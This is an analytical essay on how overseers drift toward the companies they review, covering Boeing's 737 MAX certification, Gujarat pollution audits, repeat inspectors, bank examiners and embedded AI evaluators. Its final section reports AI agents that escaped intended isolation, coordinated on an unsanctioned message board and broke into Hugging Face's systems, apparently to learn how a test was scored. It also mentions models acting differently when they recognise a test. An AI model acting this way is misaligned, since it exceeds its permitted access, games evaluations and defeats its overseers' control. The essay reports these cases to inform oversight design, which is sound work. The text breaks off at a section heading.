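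Some designees asked the right questions. One asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a designee raised the risk of faulty readings, but colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, discounted it. Another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, unless a pilot fought MCAS and ended up with the stabiliser far out of position, which is roughly what happened in both crashes.

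The information didn't reach everyone at Boeing either. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the 2012 test had gone badly. He told the committee he had relied on the programme's engineers. An FAA official who questioned only Teal would not have learned about any of these problems.

*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) describes what FAA staff knew. Boeing mentioned the redesign in briefings to various FAA employees but played down its importance. The safety assessment that Boeing submitted left out key assumptions about how pilots would react. FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash, and they first questioned Boeing about it in detail in January 2019.

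After those meetings, FAA staff wrote that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment. Managers were still reviewing the staff's report when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed. They never finished it because they considered it "overtaken by events".

### Handing over the certification work

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). The House committee took these counts from a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020). The committee and other investigators concluded that the FAA should have kept some of this work.

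The FAA's risk-based policy was to keep new or critical work for itself, but the agency relied on Boeing to identify the significant changes from earlier 737s. Boeing did not identify MCAS as one. It had presented the system as an extension of Speed Trim, which made MCAS look like a good candidate for delegation.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing was also small. Gates reports that it had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers, while Boeing's ODA unit had about 1,500 people. The unit therefore had about 32 people for each member of the FAA office, or 60 for each of the office's technical staff. These ratios exaggerate the engineering gap somewhat, because the unit also included factory inspectors and administrators. Still, 25 people could not have reviewed most of Boeing's findings in any depth.

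In a 2021 report, the Department of Transportation OIG concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, which means that enforcing the existing rules more strictly would not have been enough. The House committee also acknowledged that some designees who kept quiet had broken no rule. A designee could know about the 10-second test and not tell the FAA while still doing the job as the rules defined it. The OIG's conclusion does not clear Boeing of deceiving the FAA, because the company had admitted, in a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements.

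### Independence, communication and skill

Boeing surveyed its designees in November 2016, when certification of the MAX was well advanced. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure, meaning interference by company managers with their judgement, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The figures don't show how often pressure changed a decision, but they are high for a system in which designees are supposed to act independently of their employer. Gates cites documented cases in which managers pushed designees to approve work "without sufficient time to perform a review".

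The FAA's independence was also in doubt. Its managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on rudder cable protection for the MAX and lightning protection for the 787. In a draft survey from 2020, 56% of employees in the agency's certification service thought outside influence on the FAA was too strong and was affecting safety.

The designees who raised concerns about MCAS were independent enough to question its design, so a simple account of capture does not fit them. However, they took their concerns to Boeing colleagues instead of the FAA. Those colleagues were working to a schedule, and Boeing's senior managers had a countdown clock for it. Boeing's ODA had also replaced most of the direct conversations between designees and FAA engineers, where a designee might have mentioned the problem.

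Communication within the FAA was poor too. Its test pilots knew about the more powerful MCAS in the summer of 2016, but no one told the officials who had approved the pilots' manual. This failure had little to do with Boeing's influence or anyone's technical ability.

It's harder to say how much the FAA's lack of skill contributed. Its engineers asked detailed questions within about ten weeks of the first crash, which suggests they could recognise the important issues once they knew where to look. Before the crash they had little reason to single out MCAS, and few people to spare. More engineers would have helped, especially if some had chosen which systems to examine instead of relying on Boeing's list.

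Of the three failures, poor communication seems the most direct cause of the FAA's mistake. If one designee had reported the 2012 test, the FAA would have had a result that conflicted with its four-second assumption. But pressure on designees and the company's commercial interests help explain why nobody reported it, so better communication channels alone would not have fully solved the problem.

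### What Congress changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions correspond closely to what went wrong with MCAS:

| Problem on the 737 MAX | Change in the law |
|---|---|
| Boeing did not have to report some important information | Makers of airliners must tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command, and how those systems can fail |
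| Designees mostly reached FAA engineers through managers | Neither the FAA nor the company may forbid designees and FAA staff to speak to each other |
| Boeing chose its designees with little FAA involvement | The FAA must approve each new member of an airliner maker's ODA unit |
| Managers put pressure on designees | Supervisors who interfere with a designee's work can face civil penalties |
| Nobody at the FAA checked how quickly pilots would react | The FAA must verify such assumptions before it delegates findings on critical design features |

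The disclosure rule is probably the most valuable repair, because it puts the duty on the company instead of relying on one employee's courage. It also covers systems like MCAS. The protections for designees still depend on people reporting their own managers. The FAA also set up an office to deal with undue pressure. In early 2021 Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two cases that, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, included allegations of such pressure. A payment that small is unlikely to deter a company that could have lost hundreds of millions over simulator training.

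The problems continued after the investigations began. In a report, Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, the question Boeing's own 2012 test had raised. In a later report based on whistleblowers' accounts, the committee wrote that the FAA office overseeing Boeing was still investigating undue pressure on designees.

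Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 remain open. Under one, the FAA would update its rule on modified aircraft to deal properly with new technology in old designs, as happened with the MAX. Under the other, it would introduce clearer procedures and written records in the group that decides what training pilots need. The FAA agreed to both, but warned at the time that it would have to work with foreign regulators and that many of the changes could take almost five years.

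In October 2026 the FAA approved the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that the decision followed extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights. Boeing had once planned to introduce the plane in 2020. The delay suggests that the FAA no longer approves Boeing's designs on Boeing's schedule, but a long approval process is weak evidence that the design was checked well.

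### Boeing's reforms and the expert panel

Boeing made changes of its own. In 2019 it opened Speak Up, an online system for reporting concerns, including undue pressure. In 2021 it separated management of the ODA unit from the engineers who design aircraft and from the business units. In 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson whom designees could approach about problems at work.

The 2020 law also required a panel of outside experts and FAA staff to examine how well this was working. From March 2023 to February 2024, the panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, contains 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

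Moving the ODA unit had reduced the opportunities for interference, but the risk of retaliation remained. Some designees told the panel that after they raised concerns, their managers' behaviour changed or they received new assignments they hadn't asked for. A designee's ordinary supervisor, who set the designee's pay, could also take part in the yearly audit of the designee's work for the FAA.

Parts of the reorganisation had changed little in practice. Several engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, and Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. Many employees didn't trust Speak Up to keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. That preference is understandable in a healthy team, but telling a manager is of little use when the manager is causing the problem.

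The panel asked Boeing for measurements showing whether its protections for designees worked. Boeing supplied none, and the panel concluded that the company wasn't actively monitoring the results. This is a serious gap, especially since Boeing had already surveyed designees about pressure in 2016 and could have used those results as a baseline.

Contact between designees and the FAA was good by the time of the panel's review, and may have improved. FAA staff and designees had a familiar working relationship and shared information. But the panel objected that FAA staff sometimes asked designees to report on suppliers and factory quality when these were outside their delegated work. It recommended that the FAA stop pressing them for this information.

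The panel's concern was reasonable, since a designee who becomes a general informant may lose the trust of colleagues. But the FAA would have benefited from hearing more about MCAS from designees, including things no rule required them to report. The agency could stop asking designees to investigate matters outside their role and still encourage them to volunteer any safety concerns they have.

Better contact with designees also can't stop managers from overruling them, even when FAA engineers support their refusal to approve something. FAA employees told the panel about cases in which the agency's managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and the company's designees, without consulting either.

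The panel also worried about the loss of expertise. Experienced designees were leaving faster than Boeing could replace them, partly because many had retired during the pandemic, and the FAA's oversight staff had a similar problem. Delegation loses its main advantage if the people who know most leave and the remaining experts are too busy signing approvals to train anyone.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to repair damaged rivets, then closed it without the bolts that should have held it in place.

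This was a production failure. The approved design included the bolts, so even a perfect design review by a designee would not have prevented the accident. The relevant check was airworthiness certification, the last step before delivery, which confirms that each finished aircraft matches its design and is safe to operate.

The FAA had taken over issuing those certificates for the MAX from Boeing's designees in 2019, and it did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. The Alaska Airlines aircraft therefore left the factory with a certificate issued by the FAA. Having a government inspector instead of a company one did not help, because cabin panels already covered the area with the missing bolts by the final check.

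The accident still revealed a problem with the FAA's judgement of Boeing. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised an October 2024 report by the inspector general in a letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). In August 2023, FAA officials overseeing Boeing started a request to let the company issue airworthiness certificates again, citing steady improvement in quality. The inspector general found that the FAA's own data showed quality getting worse. The fuselage with the damaged rivets left the supplier that same month, and the accident happened before senior officials could approve the request.

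The inspector general recommended that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria for Boeing to meet before it got the power back. The FAA agreed to do so by 30 September 2025.

### Boeing gets its powers back

Boeing kept its ODA throughout these events, but in May 2022 the FAA renewed it for three years instead of the standard five. Ian Won, who ran the FAA office overseeing Boeing, wrote that the agency would look for improvements in areas including interference and independence. Before the next renewal, he expected to see proof that the changes worked.

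When that renewal came due in May 2025, the FAA granted another three years, starting on 1 June. According to Aviación al Día's *FAA extends program allowing Boeing to perform certain tasks* (2025), the agency had seen improvements "in most areas". Improvement in most areas is a weaker standard than the one Won set, because Boeing could meet it without improving in the two areas that matter most for designees.

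Boeing then regained, in stages, its authority to issue airworthiness certificates. The FAA (2025) let Boeing issue them for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 29 September 2025, a day before its deadline for setting measurable criteria, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. From 20 July 2026, the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue them for all aircraft of both types. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the FAA had also gradually raised the limit on MAX production it imposed after the door-plug accident, from 38 aircraft a month to 47.

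Having the FAA and Boeing issue certificates in alternating weeks was a sensible way to test Boeing. Over eight months, the FAA's findings about production quality were similar whether its own inspectors or Boeing's issued the certificates. If Boeing's inspectors had been much more lenient, the findings should have differed. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own, and they may be less careful when the comparison ends. Two final checks can also give similar results because both miss the same hidden faults, and the FAA's check did miss the fault in the door plug.

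The FAA argues that its inspectors can now spend more time watching critical stages of assembly, where they can catch problems earlier. The door-plug accident supports this argument, since someone watching workers close the plug could have seen that the bolts were missing. The benefit depends on whether the FAA moves the inspectors' freed time to the factory floor. Its two announcements describe a thorough review of Boeing's quality, but neither gives a numerical standard that Boeing had to meet, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was or what would reverse it.

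These decisions concern whether Boeing builds each aircraft correctly, so they provide little evidence about whether a designee could now stop a dangerous design. The most useful evidence would be a measure of how undue pressure has changed since 2016, but the available figures don't provide one. The inspector general's 2024 report counted 34 allegations that Boeing had passed to the FAA. That number can't be compared with the 39% of respondents who perceived pressure in 2016, because a survey also counts people who are too worried to complain. A rise in allegations could be good news if designees had become more willing to speak up. The FAA could find out more by having an outside body ask Boeing's designees the 2016 questions again, and publishing the answers before the ODA comes up for renewal in 2028.

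## Choosing who selects, pays and rotates the reviewers

Boeing chose the designees for the 737 MAX, paid them and set the schedule they worked to. Nobody can tell from the aircraft's history which of the rules about designees did the most harm, because the certification can't be repeated with only one of them changed. Case histories of nuclear plants and clinical trials have the same weakness. Researchers have come closer to isolating the effect of particular rules by comparing hundreds of similar sites and reviewers, in settings such as textile mills in India, medical device factories and restaurants in Florida.

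### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred audit firms from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

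By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common type of factory in the scheme, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment the researchers ran with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, to the new system for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 stayed under the old one.

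Under the new system, the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

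Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories still under the old system without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of those factories exceeded the limit for suspended particles in chimney gases, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just inside the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

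The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some cheating probably continued, because 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just inside the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a new-system factory than at an old-system one. So the improvement came from the same firms reporting differently once the factory no longer chose or paid them, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

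About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Those under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and part of it depends on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

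The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because only the dirtiest factories cleaned up. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where a factory was only slightly over. Better reports reduced pollution where the regulator was ready to punish it, so a reviewer whose findings carry no penalty should expect to have less effect.

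Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at new-system factories jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, so the bonuses probably helped. False reports were common under the old system even though it limited an audit firm to three years at one factory. A factory that had to change auditors could hire another lenient one, so rotation probably does little good if the company chooses the replacement.

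The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. A more serious limit for other industries is that pollution is easy to re-measure, because a second team can sample the same waste pipe ten days later and compare the numbers. It is harder to check whether engineers fired a bird at the weakest part of an engine. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs.

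The regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so officials can't favour anyone. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they call these figures tentative.

### When the same inspector returns

The FDA inspects factories that make medical devices, and often sends the same investigator more than once. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) examined how these repeat visits affected what an inspection revealed. The study matched 4,767 inspections with 2,863 later recalls from 2,244 plants, using data from 2000 to 2006, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

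Inspection results predicted future recalls well when the investigator was new to a plant, but became unreliable as the same investigator kept returning. Whatever the investigator concluded, the risk of a recall was also 21% higher after their second visit to a plant than after their first, and 57% higher after their third. The 57% figure is based on much less evidence, because only 171 of the inspections were third visits.

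The order of visits seems to matter more than their number. In 73% of repeat visits, the investigator had also carried out the previous inspection. Ball and colleagues found that each of these back-to-back visits was associated with a recall risk about 22% higher. When a different investigator had inspected the plant in between, each return visit was associated with a risk about 40% lower. Only 423 visits were of this second type, but the result suggests that an investigator's familiarity with a plant helps as long as someone else has inspected it recently.

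Enno Siemsen, one of the researchers, suggests in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that a plant's managers may relax their standards once they know the investigator. The evidence fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the FDA did not assign investigators at random. Repeat visits were more common at plants making devices that need the agency's strictest form of approval, and those plants might have had more recalls anyway. The researchers adjusted for device type and past recalls, and got similar results when they compared each investigator's own first and later visits. But manufacturers usually decide whether to issue a recall, so frequent recalls may partly reflect a company's honesty about its faults.

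FDA investigators who had inspected a plant before were as likely as those new to it to give it the harshest of the agency's three grades. A manager who looked for lenient investigators by counting harsh grades would therefore have seen nothing wrong.

Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found a more visible effect in Florida restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than inspectors making their second visit. Part of the gap came from differences between individual inspectors, and part from seeing the kitchen for the first time.

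Both studies concern occasional visits to places that an inspector can learn much faster than a nuclear plant, so they can't show how long the NRC should let resident inspectors stay. They are better evidence for sending in a second person from time to time.

Reviewers may also go easy on a company because they hope to work there. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Research on bank regulators is more reassuring. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found in 2014 that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. If banks mainly hired regulators to reward leniency, we would expect fewer to leave at such times. Banks may instead want people who understand demanding rules.

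### Examiners inside the bank

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He cited bank supervision as a precedent, because regulators sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

Government examiners work inside large American banks, with access to their systems and staff, according to Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on bank regulation at the University of Wyoming, in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. She says examiners can tell a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or force changes in its management. In extreme cases they can close it.

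In practice, examiners share these powers with officials elsewhere. At the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, 12 regional Reserve Banks do most of the day-to-day supervision. But the Board's staff in Washington must approve any enforcement action against a bank with more than $100 billion in assets. An examiner with a serious concern therefore has to persuade several layers of colleagues, much as a resident inspector has to persuade the NRC.

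### The Beim report

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises many of the largest banks. In 2009, after the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to study what had gone wrong. Beim (2014) told the Senate that Dudley first described the project as a study of systemic risk, but much of the final report was about the New York Fed's own culture.

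Beim had unrestricted access and wrote a 27-page report. According to Common Dreams (2014), the report described examiners who were afraid to speak up in case they made a mistake or contradicted their superiors. Managers wanted consensus, and findings grew weaker as they passed through layers of review. Bloomberg News, reporting on an abandoned plan to stop banks winning over their examiners, adds that examiners working inside banks relied on good relationships to get information and often believed that "a non-confrontational style will enhance that process".

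The examiners may have been right that they needed the bank's goodwill to get information, as the interviews with nuclear plant employees suggest, but an examiner who depends on that goodwill every day has a reason to avoid any finding that would end it.

One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim put the remark in a footnote. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2014), senior officials asked him to take it out, and he refused.

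The report is based on interviews, so it can't show how often deference changed a decision about a bank. It still deserves some weight, because the people describing the problem worked at the New York Fed and had little to gain from inventing it. The New York Fed deserves credit for commissioning the study, although it kept the report confidential at first.

### Carmen Segarra and Goldman Sachs

In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, and assigned her to its team at Goldman Sachs. She examined how the bank handled conflicts of interest and concluded that it had no firm-wide policy that met the Fed's guidance. According to Segarra, a senior supervisor pressed her to change that conclusion, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused.

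Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and journalists published extracts in September 2014. In one, the supervisor called a Goldman deal with a Spanish bank "legal but shady". The recordings suggest that the team then questioned Goldman quite gently about the deal.

The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it had dismissed her solely for her performance. Goldman said it had long had procedures for handling conflicts of interest. Segarra sued in 2013 and lost, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2015. The law she relied on protects people who report possible breaches of laws or regulations, and the courts held that the Fed's guidance was neither a law nor a regulation. They didn't decide why the New York Fed had dismissed her.

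A supervisor's job includes asking examiners to change badly supported findings, but asking for a change to spare the bank is suppression. The two requests can sound alike on a recording, and in Segarra's case the difference depends partly on whether Goldman's existing rules amounted to a policy. A written record of her original finding, her supervisor's objections and the evidence for each would have let an outsider judge which kind of request it was.

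The dispute led to a U.S. Senate hearing in November 2014. An opening statement in *Senate Hearing 113-570* contrasts former employees' complaints with a Fed official's 2011 assurance that examiners "raise those concerns forcefully with senior management". The day before the hearing, the Fed announced a review of whether differing views within its examination teams reached decision-makers.

### Silicon Valley Bank

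Silicon Valley Bank mainly served technology companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover fully. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

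The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision the following month. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had missed some important dangers and had been slow to act on several others they knew about.

| When | What supervisors found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk | Gave advice, and made a formal finding only in November 2022 |
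| November 2021 | Six basic problems with the bank's planning for a shortage of cash | Still rated this area satisfactory in August 2022 |
| May 2022 | Ineffective risk management | Lowered the governance rating three months later |
| Second half of 2022 | Widespread weaknesses in management and oversight | Spent over seven months drafting an agreement that never reached the bank |

The review describes supervisors who kept collecting evidence and looking for consensus while the bank got worse, but it found no unethical behaviour. Staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no written policy required this. In 2021 they dropped a planned agreement about the bank's computer systems because they thought policymakers wouldn't support it.

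Bringing in new supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank did less good than one might expect. In March 2021, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco assigned a new team of about 20 people, up from eight, but they inherited the view that the bank was well managed. When they found basic weaknesses that November, they hesitated to lower a rating that supervisors had confirmed only four months earlier.

In a separate investigation, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the Federal Reserve's inspector general recommended guidance requiring supervisors to consider future risks as well as financial indicators. That would help supervisors notice trouble earlier, but it would not by itself make them act on problems they had already noticed.

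The bank didn't choose or pay its supervisors the way a Gujarat factory chose and paid its auditor, and the Fed had strong legal powers. So reviewers who are independent of a company and have the authority to act may still not act in time. Hill concedes something similar about bank supervision in general. She also points out that constant supervision is expensive, which can favour large companies over smaller competitors.

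### What the safeguards cost

The best-supported change is to stop the company from choosing its own reviewer. Random assignment worked in Gujarat because any certified auditor could test waste water, and dozens of audit firms were available. In a field with few experts, a random draw could send someone who doesn't understand the product. An outside body could instead choose from a shortlist of people with the right knowledge. This would offer less protection than a random draw, because companies could lobby that body.

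Central payment needs an institution to collect the money, set the fee and deal with complaints. The fee also has to cover the work, which the old fee in Gujarat often didn't. A flat fee suits a task of predictable length, such as three one-day visits, better than an investigation that may turn up something unexpected. Paying by the hour would avoid that problem but reward slow work.

Rotation has the clearest drawback, since every departing reviewer takes knowledge of the site with them. The device study suggests that less would be lost if a second reviewer covered one inspection and the first then returned. Where reviewers are on site permanently, a visiting colleague could take over for a few weeks, as GAO once suggested for nuclear plants. The Silicon Valley Bank case suggests that newcomers could also write down their own assessment before reading their predecessors' ratings, which would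 take some time but make it easier to disagree.

Re-checks require a second team with the same access as the first, and companies may resist giving it. When the review is mostly a matter of judgement rather than measurement, the second team can examine the same evidence separately and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. Disagreement would show which judgements need a closer look, but it wouldn't prove that the first team was biased.

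A waiting period before reviewers can join the company is meant to keep them from favoring it in the hope of a job. A law passed in 2004 requires senior bank examiners to wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised. Longer waits would make reviewers harder to recruit, especially in fields where most of the jobs are at the companies under review. The evidence on later employment is mixed and doesn't justify a very long wait.

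None of these measures would have made the Fed act faster on Silicon Valley Bank, but a deadline might have. For instance, a serious finding that stays open for three months could go automatically to a named official, who must act or explain in writing why not. Some cases would reach that official too early, and reviewers might avoid calling a problem serious so that the deadline doesn't apply.

### Measuring drift

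Reviewers rarely notice themselves becoming more sympathetic to a company, so someone else has to look for signs of it. Most of these signs also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | How to measure it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disagree with the company less often | Share of the company's safety conclusions that they dispute each year | The company has improved |
| Findings become softer before publication | Changes between the first draft and the final version, and who asked for them | The first draft was wrong |
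| Serious problems reach senior officials late | Days from the first written record of a problem to formal action | The evidence was unclear |
| Newcomers find more than established reviewers | Findings by each at the same site | Newcomers report trivial problems |
| Results cluster just inside a limit | Comparison with independent measurements | The company aims for the limit to save money |
| Failures follow clean reviews | Recalls, accidents or other failures after each clean result | No reviewer could have foreseen them |

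A single measure can easily mislead. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings, so anyone counting only findings would have thought the bank's supervisors were tough. The time the supervisors took to act on those findings would have been a better warning sign.

The company and the reviewer both benefit from figures that look good, so neither should collect them alone. Reviewers who know their disagreements are being counted can also add trivial ones, such as the paperwork errors that FAA staff often reported at companies with delegated powers. Someone with technical knowledge therefore needs to read a sample of the findings each year and judge whether the problems they describe could cause serious harm.

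## Placing outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators tested AI models mostly just before launch. In autumn 2026, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) took in embedded evaluators. These evaluators belong to an outside organisation but work inside the company to assess its models and safety practices.

### Why testing a finished model seemed too little

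OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the older arrangement. Evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements and tested models before release. Some received early checkpoints or versions with fewer safety restrictions, and several could read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Evaluators needed OpenAI's approval before publishing, and their contracts with OpenAI treated the output of unreleased models as confidential.

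This work sometimes changed what OpenAI did. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, the company asked outsiders to review its estimate of how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to cause harm. OpenAI changed its method in response and explained why it rejected some suggestions.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, wanted access much earlier. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. The first is that a model may do serious damage during internal use, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. The second is that it may behave differently when it recognises a test. Brundage and colleagues make similar points. The third is that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model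 runs, and evaluators can't examine those procedures by testing the model.

Apollo's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), some of the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. It also found that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

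All of this happened during development, so an evaluator waiting for the finished model would have had nothing to test. An embedded evaluator might have missed it too, but could at least have asked beforehand how OpenAI knew the agents were isolated. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made the argument, but the Hugging Face case still supports the argument.

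METR had also run into the limits of reviewing a company mainly from documents. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review dated May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and vague answer options, and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model. METR found this weakness without being embedded at Anthropic, but it could only recommend that the company collect better evidence.

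### The September promises

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his promise of permanent access in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay called for the industry to slow down for two reasons: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which made progress much faster, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a large group of misbehaving agents could do. He urged every leading AI company to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

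His first proposal was that each company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for its competitors.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he also used the phrase "employee-like access".

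Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, since a company could arguably keep it by continuing the old tests before launch. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), when OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators in November, it presented them as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

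The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside evaluations, tried to define the promise before companies could weaken it. Its open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), welcomed statements by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, then set out five conditions.

| Condition | What it asks of the company |
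|---|---|
| Independence | Use evaluators it doesn't own or govern, that do no other major business with it, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings |
| Different viewpoints | Embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements |
| Transparency | Limit non-disclosure agreements, let evaluators speak directly to the board, and redact only for a limited time and for a few specific reasons |
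| Protection | Give evaluators reasonable protection from lawsuits and loss of funding over unwelcome findings |
| Access | Give evaluators the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with employees |

More than 100 people signed in a personal capacity. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the chief executive of the research nonprofit Transluce, and staff of METR and SecureBio. The conditions therefore partly reflect what evaluators wanted for themselves. They may still be reasonable, and comparing them with the later agreements helps show how much bargaining power evaluators had.

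### Who went in, and to do what

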